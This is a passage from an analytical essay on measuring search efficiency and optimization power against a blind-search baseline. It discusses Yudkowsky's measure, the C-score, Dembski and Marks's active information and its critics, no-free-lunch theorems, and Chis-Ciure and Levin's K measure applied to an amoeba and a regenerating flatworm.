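Settling what counts as a try is harder. Suppose a chemist considers a thousand molecules on paper and makes one of them in the laboratory. She made a thousand tries if every candidate she examined counts, but only one if we count just laboratory tests, which makes her score 10 bits higher. The laboratory count makes sense for a company that wants to run fewer experiments, but it leaves out the effort she spent thinking. Someone who wants to know how efficiently she thinks should count all thousand.

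Counting candidates can also hide differences in the work each one takes, as it does with the biclique attack on AES. Warren D. Smith's *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)* (2006) gives a simpler example, a weak cipher that scrambles a message in as many stages as the key has bits, with each stage depending on one bit of the key. An attacker can list the keys in a Gray code, an order in which each key differs from the one before in a single bit. Most changes come near the end of the key, so the attacker can keep the results of the earlier stages and redo only the last few. For a key of N bits this cuts the work by a factor of roughly N, or about 7 bits for a 128-bit key, even though the attacker still tries every key.

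Effort can also be measured in elapsed time, which favours blind search whenever equipment is cheap. Blind tries don't depend on one another, so they can all happen at once. With 10,000 copies of the same lock, 10,000 people could each try a different combination and find the right one before a thief who listens for clicks had finished the first dial.

### Luck and passwords

A person who wins a one-in-ten-million lottery with a single ticket has reached a 23-bit outcome. A score based on the outcome alone would put the winner 23 bits above the baseline. The equal-effort score avoids this mistake because it compares chances instead of results. The winner had the same chance as anyone else with one ticket, so the score is zero.

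Observers usually see only results and have to guess at the chances. A commenter on Yudkowsky's measure suggested treating the searcher as if it had drawn N random options and kept the best, then asking which values of N would make the observed result plausible. The best single estimate of N is about 1/*p*, which is a million for an outcome in the top millionth. But values from about 51,000 to 3 million are also reasonably plausible, if we exclude only those that would produce a result at least this good, or at least this poor, less than 5% of the time. That range is about six bits wide, so a lead of two or three bits in a single run is weak evidence of skill. A lead of thirty bits is very strong evidence, unless someone selected that run afterwards as the best of a billion.

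Repeating the test can rule out a lucky guess, but not prior knowledge. A village idiot who has learned the 40-bit password to an abandoned bank account can log in every time. He scores 40 bits above the baseline without searching.

One remedy is to adjust for the help the searcher received. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky's proposal allowed dividing optimization power by the amount of prior optimization done on the system instead of by its resources. Subtracting the help would be simple in the idiot's case, because whoever told him the password gave him 40 bits, and taking them away leaves zero. It is nearly impossible for an ordinary person, whose help includes an education and several hundred million years of brain evolution.

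A more practical remedy is to change the problem. Given a new random password, the idiot has to guess, and his score falls to zero. A locksmith would score as well on new locks, at least if they had the same weakness. Bits beyond the baseline measure everything a searcher brings to a problem, including remembered answers, so a tester interested in skill needs problems the searcher has not seen.

### Searching for the program

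Subtracting the baseline makes hardly any difference to Toby's puzzle about ten million identical bits, because the search space is so large. A trivial program can print ten million zeros on its first try and score 9,999,999 bits above the baseline. The slower bit-flipping method raises the baseline to only 23 bits, and even a year's work by the whole Bitcoin network would raise it to only about 95.

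As part of his answer, Yudkowsky preferred to discuss how easy a space is to search by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it. On this view, the candidates are programs, and the achievement is finding one that works.

This changes the figures. A sixteen-character line of Python code can print ten million zeros. At eight bits per character, someone typing random characters would produce this line about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. Finding it is therefore worth at most 128 bits, and slightly fewer if other lines of the same length also work. A pleasant song would probably need a far longer program, unless it was very repetitive. The song now counts as the greater achievement, which matches Toby's intuition.

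But Yudkowsky's change makes the score depend on the choice of programming language instead of on how one counts outcomes. In a language with a one-character command for printing ten million zeros, the same discovery would be worth 8 bits. The new dependence is usually much smaller, since a difference of 120 bits, though large for a cipher, is tiny compared with ten million.

### The C-score and repeated games

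*A universal score for optimizers*, a post on LessWrong, proposed the C-score, a measure that would let people compare how good AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is at Go with how good Deep Blue was at chess. The score is based on a comparison between the agent and a bot that picks its actions at random. The less likely the bot is to do at least as well as the agent, the higher the score. This is optimization power measured over actions instead of outcomes, and the post lists independence from computing power as one of the score's properties.

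A more useful property on the list is that an agent that picks one action at random gets the same average score in any setting. The post suggests that this may also be roughly true, under some assumptions, of an agent that tries *k* random actions and keeps the best. The arithmetic for hashes confirms it. The best of 1,000 random actions averages 10.8 bits in chess, Go or anything else, provided ties are rare and there are many more than 1,000 actions to choose from. Blind search can serve as a common zero point for different problems because its score depends almost entirely on the number of tries. All-or-nothing problems, such as finding a key, are again the exception.

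The post does not subtract the best-of-*k* score, but it discusses how to estimate a C-score in practice, and the same difficulties apply to estimating bits beyond the baseline. The simplest method is to sample random actions and count how many do at least as well as the agent's. If none of a million samples does, the agent's score is probably at least 18 bits. This method fails for a strong chess player, because random play would practically never produce anything as good.

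It is therefore much easier to show that a searcher beats the baseline than to show by how much. To test whether it does, one can run blind search a few times with the same budget and see whether it matches the searcher's result. But confirming a lead of *k* bits takes about 2^*k* times as many tries as the searcher made, or about a trillion times as many for a lead of 40 bits. The post suggests using a better optimizer to sample mostly good actions, then correcting for the bias. Its author thought this fit the intuition that one has to be about as smart as an agent to measure how smart it is.

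The post ends with a paradox about repeated games. Suppose an agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and receives that many points. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it scores log₂(10/3), or 1.7 bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, its total is 16. Of the 100 possible pairs, 15 reach at least that total, so the score rises to 2.7 bits. After ten games the score is 8.5 bits, and in the long run each further game adds about 0.6 bits. The score grows without limit even though the agent only repeats the same mediocre choice.

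Subtracting the baseline does not fix this. If only the original choice counts as a try, the baseline stays at zero and the score grows exactly as before. If each game counts as a try, the baseline after ten games is 3.3 bits, which leaves 5.2 bits, still three times the score for a single game. The gap keeps widening because the baseline rises by only one bit each time the number of games doubles, while the agent gains a nearly fixed amount per game.

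The random bot is a poor opponent here because it picks a new number each time. A commenter proposed replacing it with a bot that picks a random program and lets the program play all the games. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being picked. A program that always picks 9 is short, so the bot has some fixed chance of choosing it, and that program beats the agent however many games they play. If such a program takes 50 bits, the agent can never score more than about 50. This is Yudkowsky's move up a level, and it again works because a program that repeats an action a thousand times is barely longer than one that does it once.

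Another commenter pointed out that, in either version, merging several nearly identical actions into one still changes the agent's score but not its behaviour. The same commenter doubted whether it makes sense to measure optimization when the agent knows the payoff of every action, since such an agent seems to have no reason to choose anything but the best. Counting tries addresses this second objection. An agent that has to discover the payoffs by trying actions has a good reason to settle for less than the best, and one can ask how quickly it improves.

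### Brute force in Smith's definition

Smith also had to address brute force when he defined intelligence, but he did not use a zero point. Philosophers had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic list, and Smith added one that produces random text while a supervisor throws away everything unintelligent. He replied that the list would not fit in the universe and that the random text would take far too long. He concluded that an intelligence must work without absurd amounts of time or memory. In essence, its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out a search whose running time doubles with every added bit.

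In Smith's formal test, one program generates problems, the entity under test answers them, and another program scores the answers. The entity can use brute force, because it may submit as many trial answers as it likes before moving on and only the last one counts. But each attempt takes time, and the test compares entities by their total score after a given time. Smith's definition ranks entities against one another and does not measure any of them against blind search.

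Smith, however, describes a kind of brute-force machine that goes through all possible problem-solving programs, tests each on the problems so far, and uses whichever has done best. He proves that on every test of this kind, given enough time, it will do at least about as well as any competitor that runs in a reasonable time. The time it needs to catch up doubles with each extra bit in the competitor's program, so the one-bit rule applies to programs as well as to keys. Smith argues that nobody can improve on this in the worst case, because a faster general method would also break ciphers like AES. He admits that the obvious versions of the machine are useless in practice.

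Smith gives this machine the highest rank because he counts only final competence, not how long an entity took to reach it. If we subtract what blind search would have achieved, the machine's score depends on when the counting starts. If the effort includes the search through programs, the machine scores about zero for finding its method, because it has only done blind search at a higher level. If the counting starts after it has found a good program, it scores as high as the competitor it caught up with.

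## Active information: a baseline-subtracted measure from the evolution dispute

Active information is a score that compares a searcher with blind search. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, defined it in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) for searches that either hit a target or miss it. Dembski is also a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are the work of an intelligent agent. Most of the argument about active information concerns what he infers from it, not how he calculates it.

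### Three logarithms

Let *p* be the chance that blind search hits the target, and *q* the chance that the searcher does. Then

endogenous information = −log₂ *p*

exogenous information = −log₂ *q*

active information = log₂(*q*/*p*)

Active information is the difficulty of the problem for blind search (endogenous information) minus the difficulty that remains for the searcher (exogenous information).

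Dembski and Marks give the example of a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. A thief who tries eight different combinations has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. If the thief knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain. Eight tries then have an 8 in 3,125 chance, which is 8.6 bits, so this knowledge is worth 5 bits. The score compares the two searches at equal effort because each gets eight tries.

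In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Erik Tellgren (2007) objected that the three quantities in an early draft were just probabilities with a logarithm applied and the name "information" attached. He is right, but the objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, and optimization power is also the logarithm of a probability.

### When effort counts as information

In some of their other examples, Dembski and Marks give the searcher many tries and the baseline only one. When the target is rare, *Q* blind tries are about *Q* times as likely to hit it as a single try, so the active information is about log₂ *Q*. They state this result and point out that 1,024 machines running in parallel add only ten bits.

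The one-bit rule now also works for all-or-nothing goals, because active information uses the logarithm of the chance of success, and that chance doubles when the number of tries doubles.

If the baseline is a single try, though, a blind search that makes more tries scores above zero. A million blind tries yield 20 bits of active information without any knowledge of the problem. Dembski and Marks note that "other baselines can be used", and measuring skill requires one with the same number of tries as the searcher.

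They also divide the information by the number of tries. Suppose a program has to find a string of 131 bits. It flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if it brings the string closer to the target. Starting with every bit wrong, it needs on average 131 times the 131st harmonic number, or about 715 tries, which is 0.18 bits per try. Subtracting the baseline of log₂ 715 ≈ 9.5 bits instead gives 121.5 bits.

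The ratio has the same problem as Yudkowsky's division by resources. A blind searcher gains about 0.01 bits per try over 1,024 tries but only 0.00002 over a million, although its search method doesn't change.

### Dawkins's weasel

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how selection accumulates improvements. Its target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters drawn from 27 symbols (26 letters and a space). Each character carries log₂ 27, or 4.755 bits, so the phrase carries 133 bits. Random typing would need about 10⁴⁰ tries to produce it.

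Dembski and Marks analyse a version of the program that locks each correct letter in place and draws new letters for the rest. After *Q* tries, a given position is right with chance 1 − (26/27)^*Q*, so all 28 are right with chance

*q* = [1 − (26/27)^*Q*]^28

A search that locks each correct letter in place has about a 52% chance of finding the target phrase within 100 tries. A blind search has a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³⁹, so the active information is 125.6 bits. The program Dawkins describes doesn't lock letters. It copies its current phrase with random errors and keeps the copy closest to the target.

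The evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein calculated the figure from the number of tries needed instead of the probability of success. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (Felsenstein, 2009), he compared the monkey's 10⁴⁰ tries with about 728 for one version of the program and got 124 bits. The two methods nearly agree because the target is rare and the program reliably finds it.

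The program's active information comes from feedback about partly correct phrases. Knowing only how often each letter occurs in English provides less. Dembski and Marks calculate that it saves about 0.7 bits per character, or roughly 20 bits for a typical phrase of this length. But the hint has to be accurate. They mention *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E. A searcher who relied on normal letter frequencies to find a phrase from it would do far worse than a blind one.

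An intermediate goal can also add more difficulty than it removes. In another of their examples, the target is a 171-bit phrase of 36 characters. Finding two simpler phrases first, to learn which letters to use and how often, saves 29 bits. Finding only the first one saves 50 bits.

### No free lunch on eight problems

Dembski and Marks rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved for searches over any finite set of candidates. The theorem can be checked by hand on a very small set.

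Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are arranged in a row, and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. Two searchers get two tries each. The first always tries A and then B. The second tries A first, then tries its neighbor B if A scored 1, or C if A scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | First searcher sees | Second searcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
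| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each searcher gets every possible pair of scores twice and finds a 1 on six of the eight problems. The second searcher finds the 1 in the problem 0, 0, 1 but misses it in 0, 1, 0. Any other rule for choosing the next candidate gives the same totals, provided it never tries a candidate twice.

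In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström explains why this always happens. Picking one function at random from all the possible ones is the same as rolling a separate die for each candidate's score. Earlier rolls give no information about later ones, so it makes no difference which candidate comes next. He compares the searcher to someone looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no method of turning over the cards is better than any other.

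This is why a hill-climber, averaged over all functions, finds peaks no faster than a program that always moves downhill. Blind search performs at the average, and a search method can beat it only on a set of problems that suits that method.

Suppose neighbours in the row tend to have similar scores, so the problems 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur. The second searcher now finds a 1 on five of the remaining six problems, or 83%. The baseline, trying two candidates in random order, succeeds 72% of the time, so the second searcher is 0.2 bits above it. The first searcher succeeds on only four of the six and is 0.1 bits below the baseline, because B often has the same score as A.

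Wolpert and Macready describe a successful searcher as "aligned" with the problems it faces. They warn that structure in the problems is not enough, since the searcher also has to use the right structure. They also proposed comparing an algorithm with random search each time it improves on its best result, by counting how many tries each would need from the same point. If one candidate in a thousand is better than the current best, random search needs about a thousand tries, so an algorithm that improves after five is well ahead.

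The average problem in the theorem is easier than it may sound. English (2000), in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, showed that almost all functions look like random noise. For functions that assign a 32-bit score to each 32-bit number, fewer than one in 2^134,217,728 can be compressed by even 0.1%. In noise like this, good candidates are as common and as evenly scattered as bad ones. A thousand random tries usually reach about the top thousandth, as they do with hashes. The hardest problems are very simple ones, in which one candidate is good and all the others are equally bad. Any searcher has to look through half of the candidates on average to find the good one.

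### Giving simple problems more weight

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, asked how much a searcher can gain if simple problems get more weight than noisy ones. They used the universal distribution, which weights each problem in proportion to 2^(−*K*), where *K*, the problem's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates all its scores. Running random coin flips as a computer program produces nearly the same weights, so the distribution suits someone who assumes that an unknown program generated the problem.

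Everitt and colleagues assumed a finite search space, noise-free scores, and no repeated tries. They judged searchers by the average number of tries needed to find the best candidate. In large enough spaces some searchers do better than others, so there is a free lunch. It is limited, though, because every searcher's average still grows in proportion to the size of the space, even that of an ideal searcher that no computer could run.

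Needle-in-a-haystack problems cause this. A program for such a problem only has to give the needle's position, which takes about log₂ *N* bits in a space of *N* candidates, so each problem has a weight of at least some constant divided by *N*. There are *N* of these problems, so together they keep a fixed share of the total weight however large the space becomes. Every searcher needs (*N* + 1)/2 tries on average to solve them.

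A searcher's lead over blind search, measured by average effort, therefore can't keep rising as the space grows, but the limit may be very high. Everitt and colleagues note that for a searcher whose program is 100 bits long, the constant in their proof is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the proof would allow a lead of about 100 bits.

The average effort also doesn't show how well a searcher does on most problems, because a few needle-in-a-haystack problems can dominate it, just as the long searches after bad tips dominated the average in the example of the prize in the boxes.

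### From the score to a designer

Dembski and Marks conclude that a search can beat the baseline only if it contains accurate information about the problem. They object to calling evolutionary algorithms "creators of novel information" because, they say, the programmer put the information in. They ask researchers who simulate evolution to report how hard the problem was for blind search and how much active information the program used. This request is sensible whatever one thinks of their other views, since a simulation can look impressive merely because its author chose a convenient scoring rule.

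The article doesn't mention intelligent design, but Dembski (2009), in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, presented it as support for that view. The connection depends on the further question of how a searcher came to fit its problem.

In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) argued that finding a good search is itself a search, and that its difficulty grows exponentially with the active information one wants. A later paper with Winston Ewert gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the chance of success, averaged over all possible searches, is *p*. If a share *s* of the searches succeed with a chance of at least *q*, they contribute at least *sq* to the average, so *s* can be no larger than *p*/*q*. At most one search in 2^*k* can therefore have *k* bits of active information, and someone who picked searches blindly would need at least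 2^*k* picks, on average, to find one.

The 2010 paper also claims that if nothing is known about a problem, any departure from uniform search does worse than random search on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012), a critical blog post, called this surprising, since the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest a tie. The logarithm can account for the difference. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a searcher opens the left one 75% of the time. The searcher scores log₂(0.75/0.5), or +0.58 bits, if the prize is on the left, and log₂(0.25/0.5), or −1 bit, if it is on the right. The scores average −0.21 bits, even though the searcher finds the prize half the time, as often as one choosing at random. Averaging the chances before taking the logarithm gives the expected score of zero.

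### Are fitness landscapes random?

Häggström directed his criticism at Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, before the article on active information appeared, but it applies to both. In biology the candidates are DNA sequences and the score is fitness, roughly how well an organism with that DNA survives and reproduces. Häggström says Dembski argues that if the fitness scores look like a random pick from all possible functions, natural selection can't beat blind search, and if they don't, a designer must have arranged them.

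Häggström rejects both halves. If fitness were random in this sense, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random. Given the human mutation rate, he remarks, "we would all be dead". Real fitness scores are clustered, meaning similar sequences tend to have similar fitness.

Clustering does not require a designer either. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary science is good at explaining why. Häggström argues that uniform distributions have no special status as descriptions of nature and are seldom good models of physical or biological systems.

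Häggström uses a thought experiment to argue that the uniform distribution is not the fairest choice even for a person who knows nothing. Suppose a biologist tests a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences from all over the space and finds that the two members of each pair have nearly the same fitness. Any sensible person would expect the next pair to match too. But under the uniform distribution the scores are independent, so a person who assumes it can learn nothing about the next pair from the first thousand.

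Felsenstein and English (2015) made a related argument in *Fitness surfaces and searches* with a simple model. A "bug" starts with a random DNA sequence 1,000 letters long. It checks the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one letter and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. After this step, it is at the fittest sequence of all if it started there or one letter away. Its chance of success is therefore about 3,001 times that of a single random draw, however jagged the fitness landscape. This gives it 11.6 bits of active information without anyone having to design the landscape.

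These bits disappear if blind search may examine as many sequences as the bug. The bug examined 3,001 sequences, and drawing 3,001 sequences blindly also gives about 3,001 times the chance of a single draw. English simulated the bug on a landscape of pure noise and found that it typically stopped at a peak higher than 99.98% of all sequences. Blind search reaches that level in about 5,000 tries. The bug must check at least 3,001 sequences to confirm that it is on a peak, and roughly 3,000 more for each further move. On noise, then, the bug has no clear lead, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts.

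The example is still a valid objection to Dembski, Ewert and Marks, because they define a search only by the probabilities of its outcomes and ignore the steps in between. Some of what they count as information is just effort. Their collection of possible searches also includes ones that ignore fitness or select for lower fitness, so it is not surprising that processes resembling natural selection are rare in it.

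The bug does much better on a smooth landscape. In the smoothest case, it can reach the top within 49 moves from about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points, which gives it an advantage of 356 bits over a single random draw. It examines about 147,000 sequences on the way, which accounts for only 17 of those bits. Subtracting this baseline leaves roughly 339 bits, which come from the smoothness of the landscape.

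Felsenstein and English attribute smoothness to physics. Distant things usually interact weakly, so small changes tend to have small effects. Felsenstein had earlier pointed out that moving a pebble in his back yard doesn't rearrange the trees and fences. He and English suggest that whether a designer is responsible for the laws of physics is a question for cosmologists.

The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse raises a more basic objection in *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (2022). He says that calculating the probability of a complex adaptation requires knowing the range of possible outcomes and how likely each one is, and that biologists never have this information. Without it, nobody can calculate *p*, or therefore the active information of real evolution. The figures for the weasel program and the bug are exact only because their inventors specified everything the calculation needs.

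### The authors' reply

Dembski and Marks defend the uniform distribution with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which a person with no prior knowledge should treat all outcomes as equally likely. On this view, the distribution represents ignorance, and any departure from it is information that must have come from somewhere. They also responded directly to Häggström, who replied that uniformity is a model assumption like any other, as The Panda's Thumb reported in *Häggström* (2007).

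Felsenstein had argued that their case would at most support theistic evolution, since natural selection could do the rest if a designer made the landscape smooth. Dembski disagreed in a reply quoted in the blog post *william dembski curiouser and curiouser* (2009), saying that intelligent design is compatible with very extensive evolution and that its main claim is that people can detect design. He wrote that measuring the information evolution needs points to sources outside evolution "and thus, indirectly, to a designer".

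The weak step is inferring an intelligent source from a source of information. Suppose a burglar finds a keypad with a four-digit code and notices that four of its ten keys are worn. If each of those digits appears once, only 24 codes are possible instead of 10,000, so the worn keys provide 8.7 bits of information. The source of that information was the owner's fingers rubbing off the paint, and nobody meant to give the burglar a clue.

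A reader commenting on Dembski's blog, Uncommon Descent (2009), pointed out that every non-uniform distribution favours some outcomes over others and so has positive active information for some target. If active information always came from intelligence, a lopsided pebble that usually lands on the same side would be evidence of design.

The critics confirmed in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) that they did not question the theorems, only what follows from them. That distinction seems right. The formula correctly measures how much better a searcher does than a chosen baseline, but it can't show that the baseline describes what nature would do if left alone, which the argument for a designer also requires. Dembski was still applying the conservation of information to the origins of life in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode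 of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future.

### Estimating active information from data

Statisticians have since developed ways to estimate active information when they can run a search many times but don't know its chance of success. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, use active information to test for fine-tuning, meaning that an algorithm reaches its target much more often than chance would.

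The simplest estimate replaces *q* with the observed share of successes. Suppose a random draw hits the target one time in a thousand, and an algorithm hits it in 12 of 100 independent runs. The estimate is log₂(0.12/0.001), or 6.9 bits, with a standard error of about 0.4 bits. This estimate works for any search that succeeds reasonably often, but 100 runs without a success would give minus infinity.

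Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer also offer a method that assumes more about the search. They give each outcome *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how closely it meets a specification, then multiply its baseline probability by e^(*θf*(*x*)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If *θ* is zero, the search follows the baseline. The larger *θ* is, the more the search favours outcomes with high scores. One can estimate *θ* from repeated runs and test whether it is zero. This method uses the scores of all outcomes, including those that miss the target. Its answer will be wrong, however, if the search favours high scores in some other pattern.

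Choosing a baseline is harder when the possible outcomes have no limit, because nobody can spread probability evenly over all the whole numbers. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021), a paper on whether the constants of physics are finely tuned, cites work that extends active information to unbounded domains. In such domains, a statistician has to choose and defend a non-uniform baseline, and a different choice can change the number of bits.

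## Search efficiency in living cells

Some biologists say that cells and tissues solve problems. Sceptics reply that words like "decision" and "memory" turn into metaphors when people apply them to things without brains. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, tried to move this dispute forward with a measurement. Robert Chis-Ciure works on consciousness at the University of Sussex, and Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University. Their paper, written for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defines intelligence as search efficiency:

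K = log₁₀(cost of a random walk / cost of the agent)

Both measures of effort are averages for reaching the same goal, so K is the base-10 logarithm of the speed-up over blind search. A creature that needs a hundredth of the effort of blind search has a K of 2. Since 10 is about 2^3.32, a K of 1 equals about 3.32 bits.

The measure uses chance as its baseline because chance favours no species. A scale based on human or animal performance would assume that brains set the standard.

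### The five parts of a problem space

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, described human problem solving as a search through a space of possible states. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend this idea to cells by giving every problem space five parts. They apply it to *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP, and to *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head.

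| Part | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Configurations that matter to the problem | About 500 patches of the cell's surface | Cell densities and voltages along the body |
| Operators | Moves between states, each with a cost | Pushing out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds | Cells dividing, migrating and specializing |
| Constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Surface tension stops bulges that would tear the cell | Chemical signals fix which end grows a head |
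| Evaluation | A score for each state | Energy used per unit of distance | Difference from the normal body shape |
| Horizon | Number of steps the system looks ahead | About 1 | About 22,000 |

The horizons are the weakest part, because they are based on how long certain processes last, which is poor evidence that a cell looks that far ahead. For the amoeba, Chis-Ciure and Levin take the time cyclic AMP needs to diffuse across the cell, about 0.33 seconds, and divide it by a time step of 0.3 seconds to get a horizon of about 1. For the flatworm, they divide six hours, the length of one phase in its stem cells' cycle, by a step of one second. They admit that such figures are educated guesses.

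Neither calculation of K uses the horizon. The amoeba's K depends on its position in the dish, and the flatworm's depends on lists of genes. Both calculations measure cost in time, although the definition also allows energy. The most important part of the framework is the requirement that the random walker have the same states, possible moves and costs as the agent. If the walker is at a disadvantage, the agent looks more intelligent than it is.

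### When K adds up

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K adds across independent stages. If the overall speed-up is the product of the speed-ups at each stage, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For example, a searcher that examines a hundredth as many candidates as blind search, and uses a tenth as much effort on each, has a K of 2 + 1 = 3.

The K values of stages that follow one another don't add. Suppose an amoeba makes two journeys in 100 seconds each, and a random walker needs 17,500 seconds for each. Each journey has a K of 2.2. The totals are 200 and 35,000 seconds, so the K for the whole trip is also 2.2.

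Adding the K values of the stages can also give too low a total. On the lock with four clicking dials, the thief needs up to ten tries per dial, the same as a blind searcher working on one dial, so each stage has a K of 0 and the sum is 0. But on the whole lock the thief is 250 times faster than exhaustive search, a K of 2.4. The authors hope to use addition to locate where in an organism its intelligence arises, so they would need to show for each organism that the speed-ups multiply.

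### An amoeba crosses 100 micrometres

The amoeba in the example has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Biologists use a motility coefficient, *D*, to describe how fast an undirected cell spreads out from its starting point. Chis-Ciure and Levin use 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, a range based on tracking single cells. They estimate the time a random walk takes to cover a distance *L* as *L*²/*D*, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba that follows the chemical gradient takes about 100 seconds, according to the studies they cite. It is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than the random walk, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits.

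A strength of this baseline is that it comes from measurements of how real cells crawl. The comparison shows how much a cell gains from following the gradient, and a biologist could check it by removing the gradient and timing the same cells again.

The figure for the directed amoeba looks too fast, though. If the cell advances 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, as the paper's description of its moves suggests, it needs about 500 seconds. That lowers K to about 1.5, or 5 bits.

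The choice of random-walk formula matters less. Physicists often use *L*²/(2*D*) for movement along a line, which halves the walker's time and lowers K by 0.3. The version for a flat surface, *L*²/(4*D*), lowers K by 0.6. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that the choice hardly changes the order of magnitude.

These formulas all estimate how long the walker takes to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, but finding a target in one particular place takes much longer. If a target 20 micrometres wide sits in the middle of a dish 2 millimetres wide, a random walker that starts 100 micrometres from the target's centre takes about 23 days on average to find it, because it often wanders off towards the edge. K is then 4.3 for an amoeba that reaches the target in 100 seconds. On an endless surface the average time would be infinite. In this respect the estimates are conservative, as the paper states.

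K also depends on the distance. A random walker's time grows with the square of the distance, while the amoeba's grows in proportion to it. If the gradient extended ten times as far, K would rise from 2.2 to 3.2, although the amoeba would be doing the same thing. This example comes from Chis-Ciure and Levin, and the difference in growth rates weakens their claim that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task because both costs grow with the size of the space.

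The amoeba's K also depends on which kind of random walk serves as the blind baseline. *Intermittent Cauchy walks enable optimal 3D search across target shapes and sizes* (2026) studies searchers that choose their directions at random and can detect a target only when they pause. The walk that performs best mixes many short steps with a few very long ones. A more efficient blind walker would find the target sooner, which would lower the amoeba's K even if the amoeba searched exactly as before.

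Most of the amoeba's advantage comes from the gradient, which the random walker ignores. A cell that can tell which side has more cyclic AMP needs only to crawl that way. An iron filing pulled towards a magnet would also reach it sooner than one that drifted at random, so a positive K alone can't show intelligence.

William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist whose definition of intelligence Chis-Ciure and Levin adopt, made a similar point with iron filings. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, whereas Romeo finds a way around the wall to Juliet. James's definition requires a fixed goal and variable means of reaching it. Chis-Ciure and Levin include unforeseen obstacles in their own definition, but neither of their calculations contains one. A better test would put a barrier in front of the amoeba and measure K again.

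### A flatworm regrows its head

The flatworm example comes from *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (Emmons-Bell, Durant et al., 2019). The researchers kept flatworms in barium chloride solution, which blocks the potassium channels that cells use to control their voltage. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that could tolerate barium. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so it wasn't a permanent genetic change.

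The new heads differed from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 1.98% of the sequences examined. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K from this number in three steps:

1. They suppose that tolerance requires changing a particular set of ten genes out of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten.
2. They suppose that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries one set every 30 hours. Trying every set once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years.
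3. They divide this by the 37 days the worm actually took, which is 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The result is about 1.9 × 10²¹, so K is about 21, or roughly 70 bits.

Subtracting the blind-search baseline gives the same answer. Finding one set among 5.6 × 10²⁷ corresponds to 92.2 bits. In 37 days, 100,000 cells could make about three million tries, which accounts for 21.5 of those bits and leaves 70.7.

The paper contains a few slips that don't affect the result much. At one point it says the worm avoids "ten-billion-fold" futile exploration, but its own figure is about a hundred billion times larger. It gives the stem cells' division time as six hours in one place and 30 in another, and using six would lower K by 0.7. It also treats running through every set once as a random walk, which it isn't, but drawing sets at random would take the same number of tries on average.

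### How many combinations would work?

The calculation assumes that only one set of ten genes works, but nobody knows how many do. If ten billion sets worked, blind search would find a working set ten billion times sooner, and K would fall from 21 to about 11.

Some evidence suggests that the worm has more than one way to cope with barium. Emmons-Bell and colleagues found, as Chis-Ciure and Levin mention, that blocking either calcium channels or chloride channels prevented barium from destroying the original head. Keeping an old head is different from growing a new one, and one drug can affect the products of several genes. Still, two quite different treatments protect the worm, so more than one set of genes probably could too.

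The choice of ten genes matters even more. Nothing in the experiment singles out this number, and the authors use it only as a supposition. Keeping everything else the same, K depends on it as follows:

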